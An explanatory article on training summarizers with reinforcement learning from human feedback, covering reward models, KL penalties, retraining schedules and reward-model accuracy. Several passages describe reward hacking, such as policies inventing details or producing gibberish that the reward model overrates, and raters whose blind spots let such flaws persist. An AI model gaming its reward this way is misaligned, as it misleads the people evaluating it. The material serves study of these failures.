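# Reinforcement learning from human feedback for summarization: learned reward models and their repeated retraining

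## Why summarizers are trained on human ratings

Automatic summarization uses a computer to shorten a text while keeping its most important information. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is one way to train a language model for this task. People read competing summaries of a text and pick the best one, a second network learns to predict their picks, and the language model then learns to write summaries that the second network scores highly. Because the predictions are imperfect, a language model trained against them for long enough learns to write summaries that score well but read badly. The usual remedy is to have people rate those summaries too and then retrain the second network.

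Summaries are either extractive, copying the important passages of a text directly, or abstractive, paraphrasing them (Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues, 2019, *Neural Text Summarization*). *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) includes a short Reddit post by a twenty-year-old man who is going on his first ever date the next day. He met the girl at a festival a few days earlier, and they will cycle half an hour to the beach, though the weather is not good enough for swimming. He is nervous and wants tips on what to bring and do. An extractive summary might copy his sentence about the bike ride and his request for tips, while an abstractive one might read "nervous about a first date at the beach, need advice".

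### Imitating reference summaries

The obvious way to train a summarizer is to have it imitate good summaries. A dataset pairs each text with a reference summary written by a person. Given the text, the model predicts the reference summary one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. After each prediction, training adjusts the model to make the reference token more probable. The resulting model is called a supervised baseline.

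This procedure does not distinguish harmless errors from serious ones. The reference summary for the beach post describes its author as "terrified". When the model reaches that word, the penalty depends only on the probability it gives to "terrified". The penalty is the same whether the remaining probability goes to "nervous", a harmless near-synonym, or to "engaged", which invents a fact. Stiennon and colleagues name this as one of three faults of imitation. Another is that the model has to make every reference summary probable, including the bad ones. The third is that the model always continues a human's words in training but continues its own, mistakes included, in use. OpenAI, where the work took place, adds that a model that learns to predict what a person would write may make up facts when it is unsure.

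Bad references are not rare. The one for the beach post mentions a first date "after 3 years in a relationship", which sounds as if the poster had just come out of one. It comes from the TL;DR dataset. The research group Webis (2017) built this dataset by extracting about 4 million text-summary pairs from Reddit posts from 2006 to 2016. The posters wrote the summaries themselves, under the label "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read). According to the dataset's description on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, some users meant a real summary, while others were asking a question, seeking help or passing judgment. Stiennon and colleagues filtered the dataset to 123,169 posts with reference summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. About two thirds of these posts are about relationships.

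The other standard dataset, CNN/Daily Mail (CNN/DM), pairs news articles with their writers' bullet-point highlights, which serve as the reference summaries. Kryściński and colleagues found links to other articles, leftover web code and similar stray text in about 4% of the test set's reference summaries. The news writers also often assumed that readers had seen the headline, which the dataset omits.

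Summarizers are also hard to judge on news because reporters put the most important facts first. When Kryściński and colleagues asked people to mark the important sentences in 100 CNN/DM articles, nearly 60% of the marks fell in the first third. Copying the first three sentences, a method known as lead-3, therefore works well. Stiennon and colleagues had raters (people who judge summaries for training or evaluation) score CNN/DM summaries from 1 to 7, and lead-3 averaged 6.23 against 5.54 for the reference summaries. Lead-3 summaries are about 50% longer, which raises their scores, but they still came out slightly ahead, at 5.68, after a correction for length. A model that imitated the references perfectly would therefore score lower than lead-3. The researchers then read the 20 cases out of 143 in which raters favored lead-3 most strongly. In 13 the reference omitted a key point, and in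 10 it contained information that was not in the article.

### Word overlap as a target

A summarizer can also learn to maximize a score instead of imitating a reference summary word by word, and for years that score was ROUGE. ROUGE measures how much a machine's summary overlaps with a reference. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighboring words, and ROUGE-L measures the length of the longest series of words that appears in both in the same order.

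The beach post shows how crude ROUGE is. Stiennon and colleagues print two machine summaries of it. The supervised baseline's summary mentions a date at the beach with a girl from a few days ago and asks what to bring and do, but omits that this is a first date, which is the reason for the post. The summary from a model that learned from ratings mentions the first ever date, the bike ride and the nerves. Each summary shares 11 of the reference's 21 words, and many of the 11 are words like "to", "the" and "what". ROUGE counts only exact matches, so "nervous" gets no credit where the reference has "terrified". If the score also penalizes extra words, the baseline scores slightly higher because its summary is shorter.

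ROUGE also does not check facts. Kryściński and colleagues read 200 summaries by abstractive systems of the time and found factual inconsistencies in 60 of them. One summary used almost entirely the right words but identified a teacher who had tackled a gunman as the gunman.

The choice of reference also affects ROUGE scores, because people summarize the same text very differently. In *References Matter*, Casola, Liu and colleagues (2025) took 100 news articles with eleven human summaries each and scored every human summary against the others for the same article. The best and worst human summaries of an article differed by an average of about 35 ROUGE-1 points on a 100-point scale, a wider spread than among the machine summaries. Replacing one reasonable reference with another can change how systems rank. ROUGE nonetheless appeared in 79% of the recent summarization papers they surveyed.

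For training, the worst weakness is one that averages conceal. Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, point out that ROUGE ranks whole systems fairly reliably when it averages over many texts, but can hardly tell a good summary of one text from a mediocre one. Reinforcement learning depends on exactly that second ability, since the model learns from the score of each summary it writes. (Stiennon and colleagues later found ROUGE no better than a coin toss at predicting raters' choices between their best model's summaries.)

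### Ratings as the target

If neither imitation nor word overlap captures the quality of a summary, people can rate it directly. But reinforcement learning generates hundreds of thousands of summaries, far more than anyone could pay people to read. Researchers therefore collect a moderate number of ratings and train a network to predict how people would rate the other summaries.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used human feedback to train programs to play Atari games and control simulated robots. Raters watched two clips of a second or two each and chose the one that came closer to the goal. A network learned to predict these choices, and the program learned to act in ways the network predicted raters would prefer. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, which is hard to specify in a formula.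 Raters compared clips instead of scoring them because people found comparisons easier in some tasks. The researchers kept retraining the network on new comparisons while the program trained, and they report that this prevented the program from exploiting the network's mistakes.

Carried over to summaries, the method has these parts:

- A **comparison** is one rating. It consists of a text, two or more summaries of it, and the one the rater prefers. For the beach post, a rater might see the two machine summaries above and pick the one that mentions a first date.
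- The **reward model** is a network that learns from comparisons and gives any text and summary a single score. Training pushes the preferred summary's score above the other's, and the difference between the two scores translates into a predicted chance that a rater would prefer the first, much as a difference in chess ratings predicts who will win.
- The **policy** is the language model that writes the summaries. It usually starts out as a copy of the supervised baseline.

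In reinforcement learning, the policy generates a summary, the reward model scores it, and training makes high-scoring summaries more likely. Most work on summarization does this with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). After the policy generates a batch of summaries, PPO raises the probability of word choices that led to better-than-expected scores and lowers the probability of the others. It also limits how much one batch can change the policy, so that a few scores that are high by chance do not have too much influence.

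The reward model is most trustworthy on summaries like those the raters saw, so developers measure how far the policy has moved in total from the supervised baseline. They use KL divergence, in units called nats. If the policy writes a summary of the beach post and assigns it about 2.7 times the probability that the baseline did, that summary counts for one nat. The KL divergence is the average of such counts over the summaries the policy writes. Developers subtract a penalty on KL divergence from the reward to keep the policy near its starting point.

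A reward model is also useful without further training of the policy. For example, it can score eight summaries of the beach post drawn from the supervised baseline, and we keep the one with the highest score. This method is called best-of-n, here with n equal to eight. It is a mild form of optimization. Stiennon and colleagues calculated that best-of-8 moves the output only 1.2 nats from the baseline, and best-of-512 only 5.2.

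### The first summarizers to learn from ratings

Böhm and colleagues trained reward models for news summarization on very little data. They used an existing set of ratings for 2,500 summaries of 500 CNN/DM articles, with four machine summaries and one reference summary per article. Five crowd workers had rated each summary on a three-point scale. The best reward model was built on BERT, a pretrained language network, and learned to predict which of two summaries had the higher average rating. It could score a summary without comparing it to a reference.

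The reward model's scores correlated with the human ratings at about 0.51 on articles it had not trained on, compared with 0.26 to 0.29 for ROUGE. The researchers counted a summary as good if it had a high average rating and ranked in the top two of its group of five. Of the summaries that the reward model picked as good, 56% met that standard, compared with around 40% for ROUGE.

They then trained two summarizers on the learned reward. Five people rated the extractive one on 30 articles and gave it an average of 2.52 out of 3. Two earlier systems trained on ROUGE averaged 2.27 and 1.66, despite having higher ROUGE scores. The comparison was cleaner for the abstractive summarizer because they trained the same system once on ROUGE and once on the learned reward. With the learned reward, its average rating from three people across 20 articles was 2.20 instead of 1.75, while its ROUGE-1 score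 was 39.2 instead of 40.9.

These evaluations are small. The extractive summarizer's reward also included a hand-set bonus for each of the article's first three sentences that it chose, so some of the gain may come from lead-3 rather than from the ratings. In the abstractive system, the learned reward trained only the part that selects sentences, and the part that rephrases them still got facts wrong. For example, one summary had the boxer Mayweather promising to be on time, when his opponent, Pacquiao, had made that promise. Böhm and colleagues also never collected ratings of the new summarizers' output to retrain the reward model, so the experiment does not show what longer training against that model would have done.

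Two OpenAI papers took up that question with larger models and more ratings. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) gathered up to 60,000 ratings per summarization model, each a choice among four summaries, and retrained the reward model repeatedly while the policy was learning. Stiennon and colleagues (2020) collected nearly 65,000 comparisons of two summaries, in large batches between training runs.

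### Two gaps

A summary can get a high score from the reward model without being good for two different reasons, and the evidence about retraining is hard to understand without distinguishing them.

The reward model's scores may differ from the raters' judgments because it is trained on a limited number of comparisons over a narrow range of summaries. OpenAI calls it only a proxy for human preferences. If raters have mostly picked summaries that end by asking for advice, the reward model may give a high score to a summary about a beach date that asks for advice three times, which no rater would choose but which raters have not been asked to judge.

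Raters may not judge the quality that developers want. Ziegler and colleagues found that their raters preferred lead-3, which copies the first three sentences, to the reference summary for 97% of TL;DR posts. The researchers concluded that the raters were not judging the intended quality. Stiennon and colleagues, who trained their raters closely, found that simple copying did poorly on TL;DR. They had filtered out some of the worst references, which may explain part of the difference, but the instructions and supervision had also changed.

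Better models have not closed the second gap. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) had people rate human summaries against those of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on five datasets other than these two. The human summaries scored higher for informativeness and faithfulness, while the GPT and Claude summaries scored higher for coherence. Liu and colleagues suspect that earlier studies favored machines because raters who give only one overall verdict can mistake fluent writing for good content. Their own raters' overall rankings do not directly support this explanation, since those also favored the human summaries. In a study by Casola and colleagues, three student raters working with other texts generally rated machine summaries above human ones.

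Fresh ratings of the policy's latest summaries directly address the first gap, because they show where the reward model's scores differ from the raters' judgments. They do not narrow the second gap if the same people keep judging in the same way.

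## How the reward model is trained, used and retrained

A round consists of rating summaries, training the reward model and training the policy. The next round starts with raters comparing summaries that the new policy wrote. Another round is meant to find and correct cases where the reward model scores a kind of summary higher than the raters would. Whether this works depends on which summaries the raters compare and what the reward model can learn from each pair.

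### From comparisons to scores

A language model turns a text into a long list of numbers, then uses the list to compute a probability for every possible next token. The list has 2,048 entries in the smaller of the two models that Stiennon and colleagues trained on ratings. To make a reward model, they copied the supervised baseline and replaced the last step with a linear head, which multiplies each entry by a weight and adds up the results to produce a single number, the score. The head's weights start random, and training adjusts them together with the rest of the network. The reward model starts from a language model because it needs to process English, and a few thousand comparisons could not teach it that.

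For each comparison, training lowers this loss:

> loss = −log σ( r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected) )

Here x is the text, r is the score of a summary of that text, and σ is the sigmoid function, σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)). The sigmoid converts a difference in scores into the predicted chance that a rater will prefer the first summary. A difference of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 73%, 2 gives 88%, and 5 gives more than 99%.

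Suppose the reward model gives 1.5 to the beach summary that mentions a first date and 0.5 to the one that omits it. The model then predicts a 73% chance that a rater prefers the first. The loss is 0.31 if the rater does prefer it and 1.31 if the rater picks the other. The gradient on the two scores is proportional to the probability the model assigned to the choice the rater didn't make, so an unexpected rating changes the model more than an expected one.

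If 73 of 100 raters choose the first summary, the training updates that widen the gap between the two scores balance those that narrow it when the first summary scores about 1 point higher. The difference in scores therefore reflects how often raters prefer one summary to another, not how much better they find it. A misspelled name that every rater notices can lower a summary's score more than an invented fact that half of them miss.

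The loss also doesn't determine the overall level of the scores, since adding 100 to both summaries' scores leaves it unchanged. After training, Stiennon and colleagues therefore shifted all scores so that the reference summaries averaged zero. This sets the level only on average. Raters never compare summaries of different posts, so the ratings don't determine whether a score of 2 on one post means the same as a 2 on another.

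Ziegler and colleagues collected four-way choices, which yield more information from each reading of the text. The loss for such a choice is the negative logarithm of e^r for the chosen summary divided by the sum of e^r over all four. With two summaries, this is the pairwise formula above. Ziegler and colleagues made a single pass through the comparisons because a large network can easily overfit to so little data. Stiennon and colleagues also made a single pass, but they trained three to ten copies of each reward model from different random starts and kept the one that best predicted held-out comparisons.

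The formula assumes that a rater's chance of error approaches zero as the difference in quality grows. Christiano and colleagues thought this unrealistic and built in a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, which keeps every predicted probability between 5% and 95%. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the OpenAI summarization work with openly available models in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*. Their reward models were right more often when the two scores were further apart, but their accuracy did not closely match the probabilities the sigmoid predicted.

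### What the policy maximizes

Once the reward model has finished training, the policy writes summaries and receives a reward for each:

> R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[ π(y|x) / π_start(y|x) ]

The first term is the reward model's score for summary y of text x. In the second, π(y|x) is the probability that the policy writes this summary, and π_start(y|x) is the probability that the starting model would write it. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own summaries is the KL divergence. β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Stiennon and colleagues used 0.05 in their main runs. With that value, a summary loses half a point if the policy is 22,000 times (10 nats) as likely to write it as the starting model, which was their supervised baseline.

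The KL term keeps the policy near its starting point. It also rewards varied output from the policy, which might otherwise settle on one way of writing. Ziegler and colleagues trained a small model to continue passages from books, rewarding continuations that a sentiment classifier scored as positive. Without the KL term, two separate continuations of one passage both began "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The classifier had been trained on product reviews, and nothing in that training had made it penalize gibberish.

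A suitable β depends on the scale of the scores, so a value that works for one reward model may be wrong for another. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their scores to a variance of 1 and used a β of 0.03 for Reddit posts and 0.1 for news. In some other experiments, they chose a target KL divergence instead and adjusted β automatically after each batch.

The KL penalty also discourages drift without preventing it. Two of the small models that Huang and colleagues trained with β at 0.05 reached KL divergences of about 50 and 85 nats. They still had a higher total reward than the other runs, because they had found text whose score outweighed the penalty. Some of their summaries ran whole sentences together without spaces, and GPT-3.5, which served as the judge, preferred their output to the reference summaries less than 20% of the time.

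Training the policy at this stage requires only posts, not reference summaries, so Stiennon and colleagues could use a larger set of about 288,000 posts, including those whose reference summaries they had filtered out. The policy generated a million summaries in each run, or three or four per post.

### One score for a whole summary

The reward model scores a summary only at its end. Raters judge whole summaries, so their comparisons do not directly show which words led to the preference. Huang and colleagues read the score at the end-of-text token, and the loss trains only that score. The network also outputs a number at every earlier token, but these numbers are meaningless. In one example, nearly all of them are negative, mostly below −3, while the valid score at the end is 0.65.

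Huang and colleagues gave a fixed score of −1 to summaries that never end, because these have no valid score. The penalty also discourages rambling. Ziegler and colleagues similarly gave −1 to any summary without a line break between its 55th and 75th tokens.

PPO uses a separate network, the value function, to estimate which word choices did better than expected. It predicts the finished summary's reward from the part written so far, and a word did better than expected if the prediction rises after it. Stiennon and colleagues started the value function as a copy of the reward model and kept it separate from the policy, because training a shared network could damage the policy early on. The KL penalty can be calculated for each token without such a prediction, because the logarithm for a whole summary is the sum of the logarithms for its tokens.

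Because the reward model scores a summary only at the end, a high score for one that covers the post well but invents a detail makes the whole text more likely, including the invented detail. Over many samples, training can favor good coverage without favoring invented details, but only if the reward model tends to score summaries lower when they contain them. Otherwise, the policy learns to invent details.

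### When to retrain

In the simplest schedule, raters compare summaries from the starting model, the reward model trains once on those comparisons, and the policy trains against the frozen reward model until the run ends. Schedules with retraining differ in how often new ratings come in. In online collection, raters judge the policy's summaries while it trains, and in batched collection, they judge a large set between training runs.

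Christiano and colleagues worked online, and Ziegler and colleagues brought this to summarization with a formula for how many ratings must have arrived before the policy writes its nth summary:

> l(n) = N₀ + (N − N₀) × ( 1 − (1 − n/2,000,000)² )

N₀ is the number of ratings collected before policy training starts, N is the final number, and two million is the number of summaries the policy writes in the run. For example, with the paper's largest N, 60,000, and an assumed N₀ of 10,000, the schedule requires 31,875 ratings by the time the policy has written half a million summaries, 47,500 by one million, and 56,875 by one and a half million. Most of the new ratings are therefore collected early, with 21,875 in the first quarter of the run and 3,125 in the last.

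If too few ratings had arrived, training paused. To keep the raters busy, the program always had at least 1,000 requests waiting for them.

The reward model was trained once before the policy started training and 19 more times during the run, at equal intervals of ratings, roughly every 2,500 in the illustration. The first retraining would come after about 50,000 summaries and the last after about 1.55 million. Even with this online schedule, the reward model would therefore stay fixed while the policy generated its final 450,000 summaries, though the policy's learning may also have slowed by then.

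For each retraining, the researchers discarded the old reward model, added a new, randomly initialized head to the pretrained language model, and made one pass through all the ratings collected so far, so old and new ratings counted equally. They also tried combining the reward model and the policy in one network with two outputs, hoping that the reward model would keep pace with the policy. This failed because the policy had two million summaries to learn from and the reward model had at most 60,000 ratings. Training both together throughout would have required many passes over the ratings, which would have caused overfitting.

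Ziegler and colleagues considered online collection necessary for their best summaries, yet they advised against doing it that way again. They report three troubles:

- **Software.** Rating, reward training and policy training ran as one interlocked system, and a bug in any part broke the whole run.
- **Debugging.** It was hard to change one part while the others kept moving. The researchers often had to switch to a frozen setup to find a fault and then switch back.
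- **Quality control.** Raters had to answer quickly, and by the time a check exposed a poor rater, the reward model might already have trained on that person's ratings.

The last of these seems to have harmed the results most, since the researchers say data quality limited them. Scale AI, which supplied the raters, tested them by mixing in questions on which trusted raters had agreed. These questions used summaries from the starting model, so raters could not at first tell them from the real work, but they began to stand out as the policy changed its style. An early version of the task asked raters for marks from 1 to 10, which drifted as the policy changed and raters adjusted to the new summaries.

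Training could run with little supervision. In one case, a bug flipped the sign of both the reward and the KL term while a policy was learning to write cheerful text. Raters had been told to mark sexually explicit text very low, so with the reward reversed, the policy learned to write only sexually explicit text. The researchers were asleep and didn't find out until training had finished. They suggest letting any rater stop a run.

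They recommended collecting ratings in batches. Developers collect ratings on a batch of summaries from the starting model, train the reward model, and then train the policy with the reward model frozen. They then collect ratings on a batch from the new policy and repeat the process. This lets developers test each part separately and gives them time to check the ratings before training on them. The drawback is that the policy can exploit a flaw in the reward model for a whole training run before any rater sees the result.

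The terms have since changed somewhat. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, call a schedule periodic if it retrains the reward model from its initial state on all data so far, in their case after every 25,600 comparisons. They reserve "online" for training that adjusts both the reward model and the policy slightly after every 64 comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues, who trained the reward model from its initial state 19 times, fall between the two. Periodic retraining works better with shorter periods but then requires more full training runs, which small continuous adjustments avoid.

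*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) systematically sets out the other choices that arise when training in batches. The reward model can train on all comparisons or only on the latest batch, and the policy can restart from the supervised baseline or continue from the previous round. Continuing saves computation, but the policy may keep flaws learned in earlier rounds.

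### Four generations of reward model

Stiennon and colleagues followed the advice to work in batches. They trained four generations of reward model, each on all the comparisons collected by then.

| Generation | Comparisons | Of which new | Where the new summaries came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10,790 | 10,790 | An early supervised model and the reference summaries |
| Second | 41,914 | 31,124 | Mostly a larger supervised model; also best-of-8 picks by the first reward model |
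| Third | 47,145 | 5,231 | Mostly best-of-8 and best-of-63 picks by the second reward model, and a PPO policy that trained on the first |
| Fourth | 64,709 | 17,564 | Mostly three PPO policies that trained on the third reward model; also its best-of-8 to best-of-512 picks |

The comparison totals are a poor guide to how much correction took place. The second generation added by far the most comparisons, but only 13% of them included a summary that an earlier reward model had picked. The rest compared supervised models' summaries with each other or with references. Such pairs make the reward model more accurate on ordinary summaries, but they can expose a flaw in it only if an ordinary summary happens to trigger it. The third generation added 5,231 comparisons, but 92% of them included a summary optimized against a reward model. In the fourth, 69% of the new comparisons included a summary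 from a PPO policy. Across all the final reward model's training data, that share is less than a quarter.

The policies also moved further from the baseline each time. The one trained on the first reward model had a high β of 0.35 and reached a KL divergence of only 1.8 nats from the baseline. For the third reward model, the researchers lowered β to 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05 and got policies at 3.8, 9.4 and 19 nats. Raters compared thousands of pairs of summaries from the last two. The final small policy, trained on the fourth reward model, moved 18 nats, about as far from the baseline as the summaries that reward model had trained on. This is only partly reassuring, because two policies can have the same KL divergence from the baseline and still write quite different summaries.

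The retraining was not a controlled experiment. The researchers say they had no systematic plan for choosing which policies to sample from. Later reward models also had better training settings and cleaner data, and model size grew from 1.3 billion parameters in the first generation to 6.7 billion in the second. Any of these changes could explain an improvement from one generation to the next.

Raters' standards can also shift over months of work, and a reward model trained on old and new comparisons together would then be fitted to two different standards. Most batches therefore included some pairs of a baseline summary and a reference summary as a check. The share of raters preferring the baseline stayed about the same throughout.

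One likely reason there were only four generations is the amount of computation and labor required. Training the larger policy once took about 320 GPU-days, and raters spent thousands of hours on the comparisons.

### How a round closes a hole

A hypothetical example shows what a round of retraining can repair. Let c be the number of important points a summary covers and e the number of details in it that the post does not support. Suppose careful raters judge by c − 2e, so that one unsupported detail cancels two covered points. The reward model in this example also uses a weighted sum of c and e.

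The first batch of comparisons comes from the supervised baseline, and by chance none of its summaries contains an unsupported detail. When raters compare a summary that covers three points with one that covers a single point, they choose the fuller one 88% of the time. From many such pairs, the reward model learns a weight of 1 on c. But e is zero in every summary, so the weight on e never affects the loss, and the reward model would predict this batch equally well with a weight of −2, 0 or anything else. The weight therefore keeps its initial value, which depends on the starting network and the random head. Suppose that value is +0.5, so the trained reward model computes c + 0.5e.

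Before training, the policy's summary of the beach post mentions the first date and the trip to the beach, and invents nothing (c = 2, e = 0). After training, the summary also mentions the request for tips, but it invents a picnic, a borrowed bicycle and a girl who loves surfing (c = 3, e = 3). The reward model scores the old summary 2 and the new one 4.5. This difference of 2.5 corresponds to a predicted 92% chance that a rater will prefer the new summary. By the raters' own standard, the old summary is worth 2 and the new one −3, so they prefer the new one less than 1% of the time.

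Whether the KL term could have prevented this depends on β. Ziegler and colleagues show that, for a given β, the policy with the highest possible reward after the KL penalty writes each summary with a probability proportional to π_start(y|x) × e^(r/β). Suppose the baseline writes the embellished summary a million times less often than the plain one. With β at 0.35, the extra 2.5 points multiply its relative frequency by about 1,300, and it stays rare. With β at 0.05, they multiply it by e^50, and the best policy almost always writes the embellished summary. Real training stops well short of this optimum but moves in the same direction. A β low enough to let the policy improve a lot can also let it find summaries that the reward model overrates and the baseline almost never writes.

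In the second round, raters compare the new summary with the old one. About 993 of 1,000 ratings favor the old summary, whereas the reward model predicted 76. With the weight on c held at 1, the new summary's score minus the old one's is 1 + 3w, where w is the weight on e. To match the raters, this difference has to equal −5, so w moves from +0.5 to −2. The reward model now scores summaries by c − 2e, exactly as the raters do. A policy that trains on it loses two points for every invention, so it can no longer raise its score by inventing things.

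The reward model has to get the size of the weight w right as well as the order of the two summaries. It ranks this pair correctly once w falls below −1/3. If training stopped at w = −0.4, the old summary would score 2 and the new one 1.8. But a summary with three covered points and two inventions would score 2.2, beating both, although the raters would value it at −1. The policy would then move to writing summaries with two inventions instead of three.

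The example held the weight on c at 1, but in practice the old comparisons have to keep it there. The new pair only requires that the weight on c plus three times the weight on e equal −5, which many combinations satisfy. If both weights started at zero and the reward model trained only on the new pair, they would move in the ratio 1 to 3 and arrive at −0.5 and −1.5. That reward model would rank the new pair correctly but penalize a summary for covering the post. Retraining on all the comparisons so far prevents this, because the first batch contains many pairs that differ only in c.

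Careless answers weaken the correction. If raters answer at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, the embellished summary wins 5.6% of its comparisons, and training with the plain loss gives a weight of about −1.3. A loss that accounts for random answers, as theirs did, would still give −2.

A real reward model has billions of weights, and nobody can tell by inspecting them which one rewards summaries that invent a picnic. Correcting the scores of one kind of summary can also unintentionally change the scores of others. But as in the example, raters can correct how the model scores a feature only if that feature differs between the two summaries in some of the pairs they see.

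### Holes that stay open

Suppose that in the second round the raters compare two summaries from the new policy. Both contain three unsupported details, but one covers four points and the other covers three. Because the unsupported details cancel out, the scores differ by 1 whatever the weight on e. The reward model predicts that 73% of raters will choose the fuller summary, and 73% do. Ten thousand more pairs like this would leave the weight on e unchanged, so the flaw in the reward model would remain.

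Asghari and colleagues found the same thing when they looked for the pairs least worth rating. Their reward model has 100 slightly different heads, and disagreement among them shows where the model is uncertain. For one request to classify a comment's sentiment, the heads disagreed least about the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." and most about "positive" and "Neutral." In their method, the policy writes sixteen answers, and raters compare the two that the heads disagree about most. This helps only if the sixteen answers differ in the relevant way; if they all contain three invented details, comparing any two of them won't reveal the problem.

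How developers pair summaries matters as much as how many pairs they collect. In the regular training questions that Ziegler and colleagues sent out during a run, all four summaries came from the same policy. Throughout the run, they also sent questions with two summaries from the starting model and two from the current policy to measure progress, and they added the answers to the training data. When nearly all of a policy's summaries share a habit, it is the answers to these extra questions that can correct it. Nearly half of the comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues added for their fourth reward model were between two summaries from the same PPO policy. The rest included several thousand pairs that compared a policy's summary with a reference or another model's output, where a shared habit could still show.

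Reusing old ratings has the same limitation. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) retrain the reward model after every 100,000 training samples without collecting new comparisons. They give more weight to old comparisons whose summaries the current policy would be likely to write. This should make the reward model more accurate near the current policy, so they also begin measuring KL divergence from that policy instead of the original one. The reweighting has to be slight, or a few comparisons would dominate. They raise the weights to the power 0.001, which turns a millionfold difference in probability into a difference in weight of about 1.4%. In the invented example, even strong reweighting would not help, because no comparison in the first batch contains an unsupported detail.

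The other kind of hole that stays open comes from the raters. A rater who likes vivid details and never checks the summary against the post would judge by c + 0.5e, just like the faulty reward model, and would prefer the embellished beach summary 92% of the time. The reward model already predicts this rate, so the pushes on its weights cancel out and it doesn't change. The developers see no problem, because the reward model accurately predicts fresh ratings of the latest policy and the raters prefer that policy by a wide margin.

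Even a small share of such raters can distort the reward model. If one in five judges this way and the others judge carefully, the embellished summary wins 19% of its comparisons. Fitting that result, again with the weight on c held at 1, gives a weight on e of about −0.8. The reward model now ranks the pair correctly but penalizes inventions too lightly. A summary that adds one covered point and one invention scores 2.2 against the plain summary's 2, while careful raters would value it at 1. In this example, the reward model starts to score such a summary above the plain one once about 12% of the raters fail to check. More ratings from the same mix of people would make the estimate of −0.8 more precise but would not move it closer to −2.

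## Tests of the reward model on existing summaries

The simplest way to test a reward model is to give it pairs of summaries that raters have judged but that it wasn't trained on, and count how often it scores the preferred summary higher. This requires no policy training. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues report accuracies mostly between 60% and 85%, which should be compared with how often two people agree about the same pair, since that is also well below 100%.

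### How often raters agree

When two raters judged the same pair in the training data, they chose the same summary 72% of the time. Carelessness probably explains some of the disagreement, but in many pairs neither summary is clearly better. In one post, a woman whose mother left when she was 14 fears crying in front of her future mother-in-law while they shop for a wedding dress. She also can't get her bridal party together. One summary covers both problems but misreports the first as doubts about trying on dresses. The other describes the fear of crying correctly but leaves out the rest. Four raters chose the first summary and three chose the second, so a reward model can match at most four of the seven raters on this pair.

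A reward model can score above 72%, the rate at which two raters agree. Suppose that in every pair, 83% of raters prefer the same summary. Two randomly chosen raters agree if both side with the majority (0.83²) or both with the minority (0.17²), which adds up to 72%. A reward model that always picks the majority's choice would agree with a random rater 83% of the time. If instead raters are unanimous on 44% of the pairs and evenly split on the rest, two raters again agree 72% of the time, but no reward model can do better than that. The best possible accuracy therefore lies between 72% and 83%. Estimating it more precisely requires several ratings per pair, and Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one so that they could cover more pairs.

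*TASTE* (2026), a dataset of preferences between machine-made graphic designs, has five ratings per pair. On average, 74.1% of raters vote with the majority, and *TASTE* uses this figure as its accuracy ceiling. A model that scores higher sides with the majority more consistently than a typical rater does. *TASTE* recommends reporting accuracy separately for pairs with lopsided votes and pairs with 3–2 votes. It treats accuracy above 78% as suspect, because the most likely explanation is that test pairs leaked into the training data or that the labels are faulty.

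### Accuracy depends on who wrote the summaries

A reference summary and a supervised baseline's summary often differ obviously in quality. To keep such obvious differences out of their measurements, Stiennon and colleagues compared pairs of summaries that the same model wrote at the same settings, which may differ only in a detail. The table gives the share of pairs in which a rater's choice matched that of another rater, a reward model or a simple rule. The smaller models have 1.3 billion parameters and the larger ones 6.7 billion.

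| Writer of both summaries | Another rater | Larger reward model | Smaller reward model | Higher ROUGE | Longer summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller supervised baseline (Reddit) | 68.6% | 70.8% | 65.8% | 57.7% | 54.4% |
| Larger supervised baseline (Reddit) | 70.8% | 69.7% | 67.5% | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| Larger trained policy (Reddit) | 60.4% | 62.3% | 57.4% | 49.9% | 55.8% |
| Larger model trained on news references | 66.9% | 66.5% | 64.8% | 55.2% | 62.4% |

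In every row, the larger reward model agrees with a rater about as often as a second rater does. ROUGE agrees with raters about 57% of the time on the baselines' summaries, but 50% on the trained policy's. On the trained policy's summaries, the larger reward model still agrees about 62% of the time. The smaller one agrees 57% of the time, which is hardly better than picking the longer summary.

The larger reward model's accuracy also drops by 7 or 8 points on the trained policy's summaries. Raters agree less about these summaries too, presumably because most are decent and resemble each other, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that the model judges unfamiliar writing badly. By the same calculation as before, 60.4% agreement between raters puts the best possible accuracy between about 60% and 73%. The reward model may be at this limit or ten points below it. This range is uncertain, because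 the 60.4% has a standard error of 5.9 points.

This row matters most for retraining because it is the only one with summaries from a policy trained against the reward model. But the same policy wrote both summaries in each pair, so the 62% can't show whether the reward model overrates a trait that all the policy's summaries share, such as invented details.

The news row tests transfer, because the reward models were trained only on ratings of Reddit summaries. The larger model agrees with raters 66.5% of the time, nearly matching the 66.9% agreement between raters. For the smaller model, the paper's main text gives 62.4%, but its appendix gives 64.8% and lists 62.4% as the figure for picking the longer summary. The main text's figure probably comes from the wrong column.

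That 62.4% also makes the transfer result less impressive, because on news a rule that only counts length comes within about four points of the larger reward model. The reward model gives the longer news summary the higher score in 64.7% of pairs. Some of its success on news may therefore come from a bias toward longer summaries that the raters also have.

### Small edits and swapped roles

Stiennon and colleagues had raters improve existing summaries with minimal edits, because independently written summaries differ in too many ways to show what a reward model responds to. Other raters, who didn't know which version had been edited, preferred the edited one 84.1% of the time. The smaller reward model scored the edited version higher 79.4% of the time, and the larger one did so 82.8% of the time.

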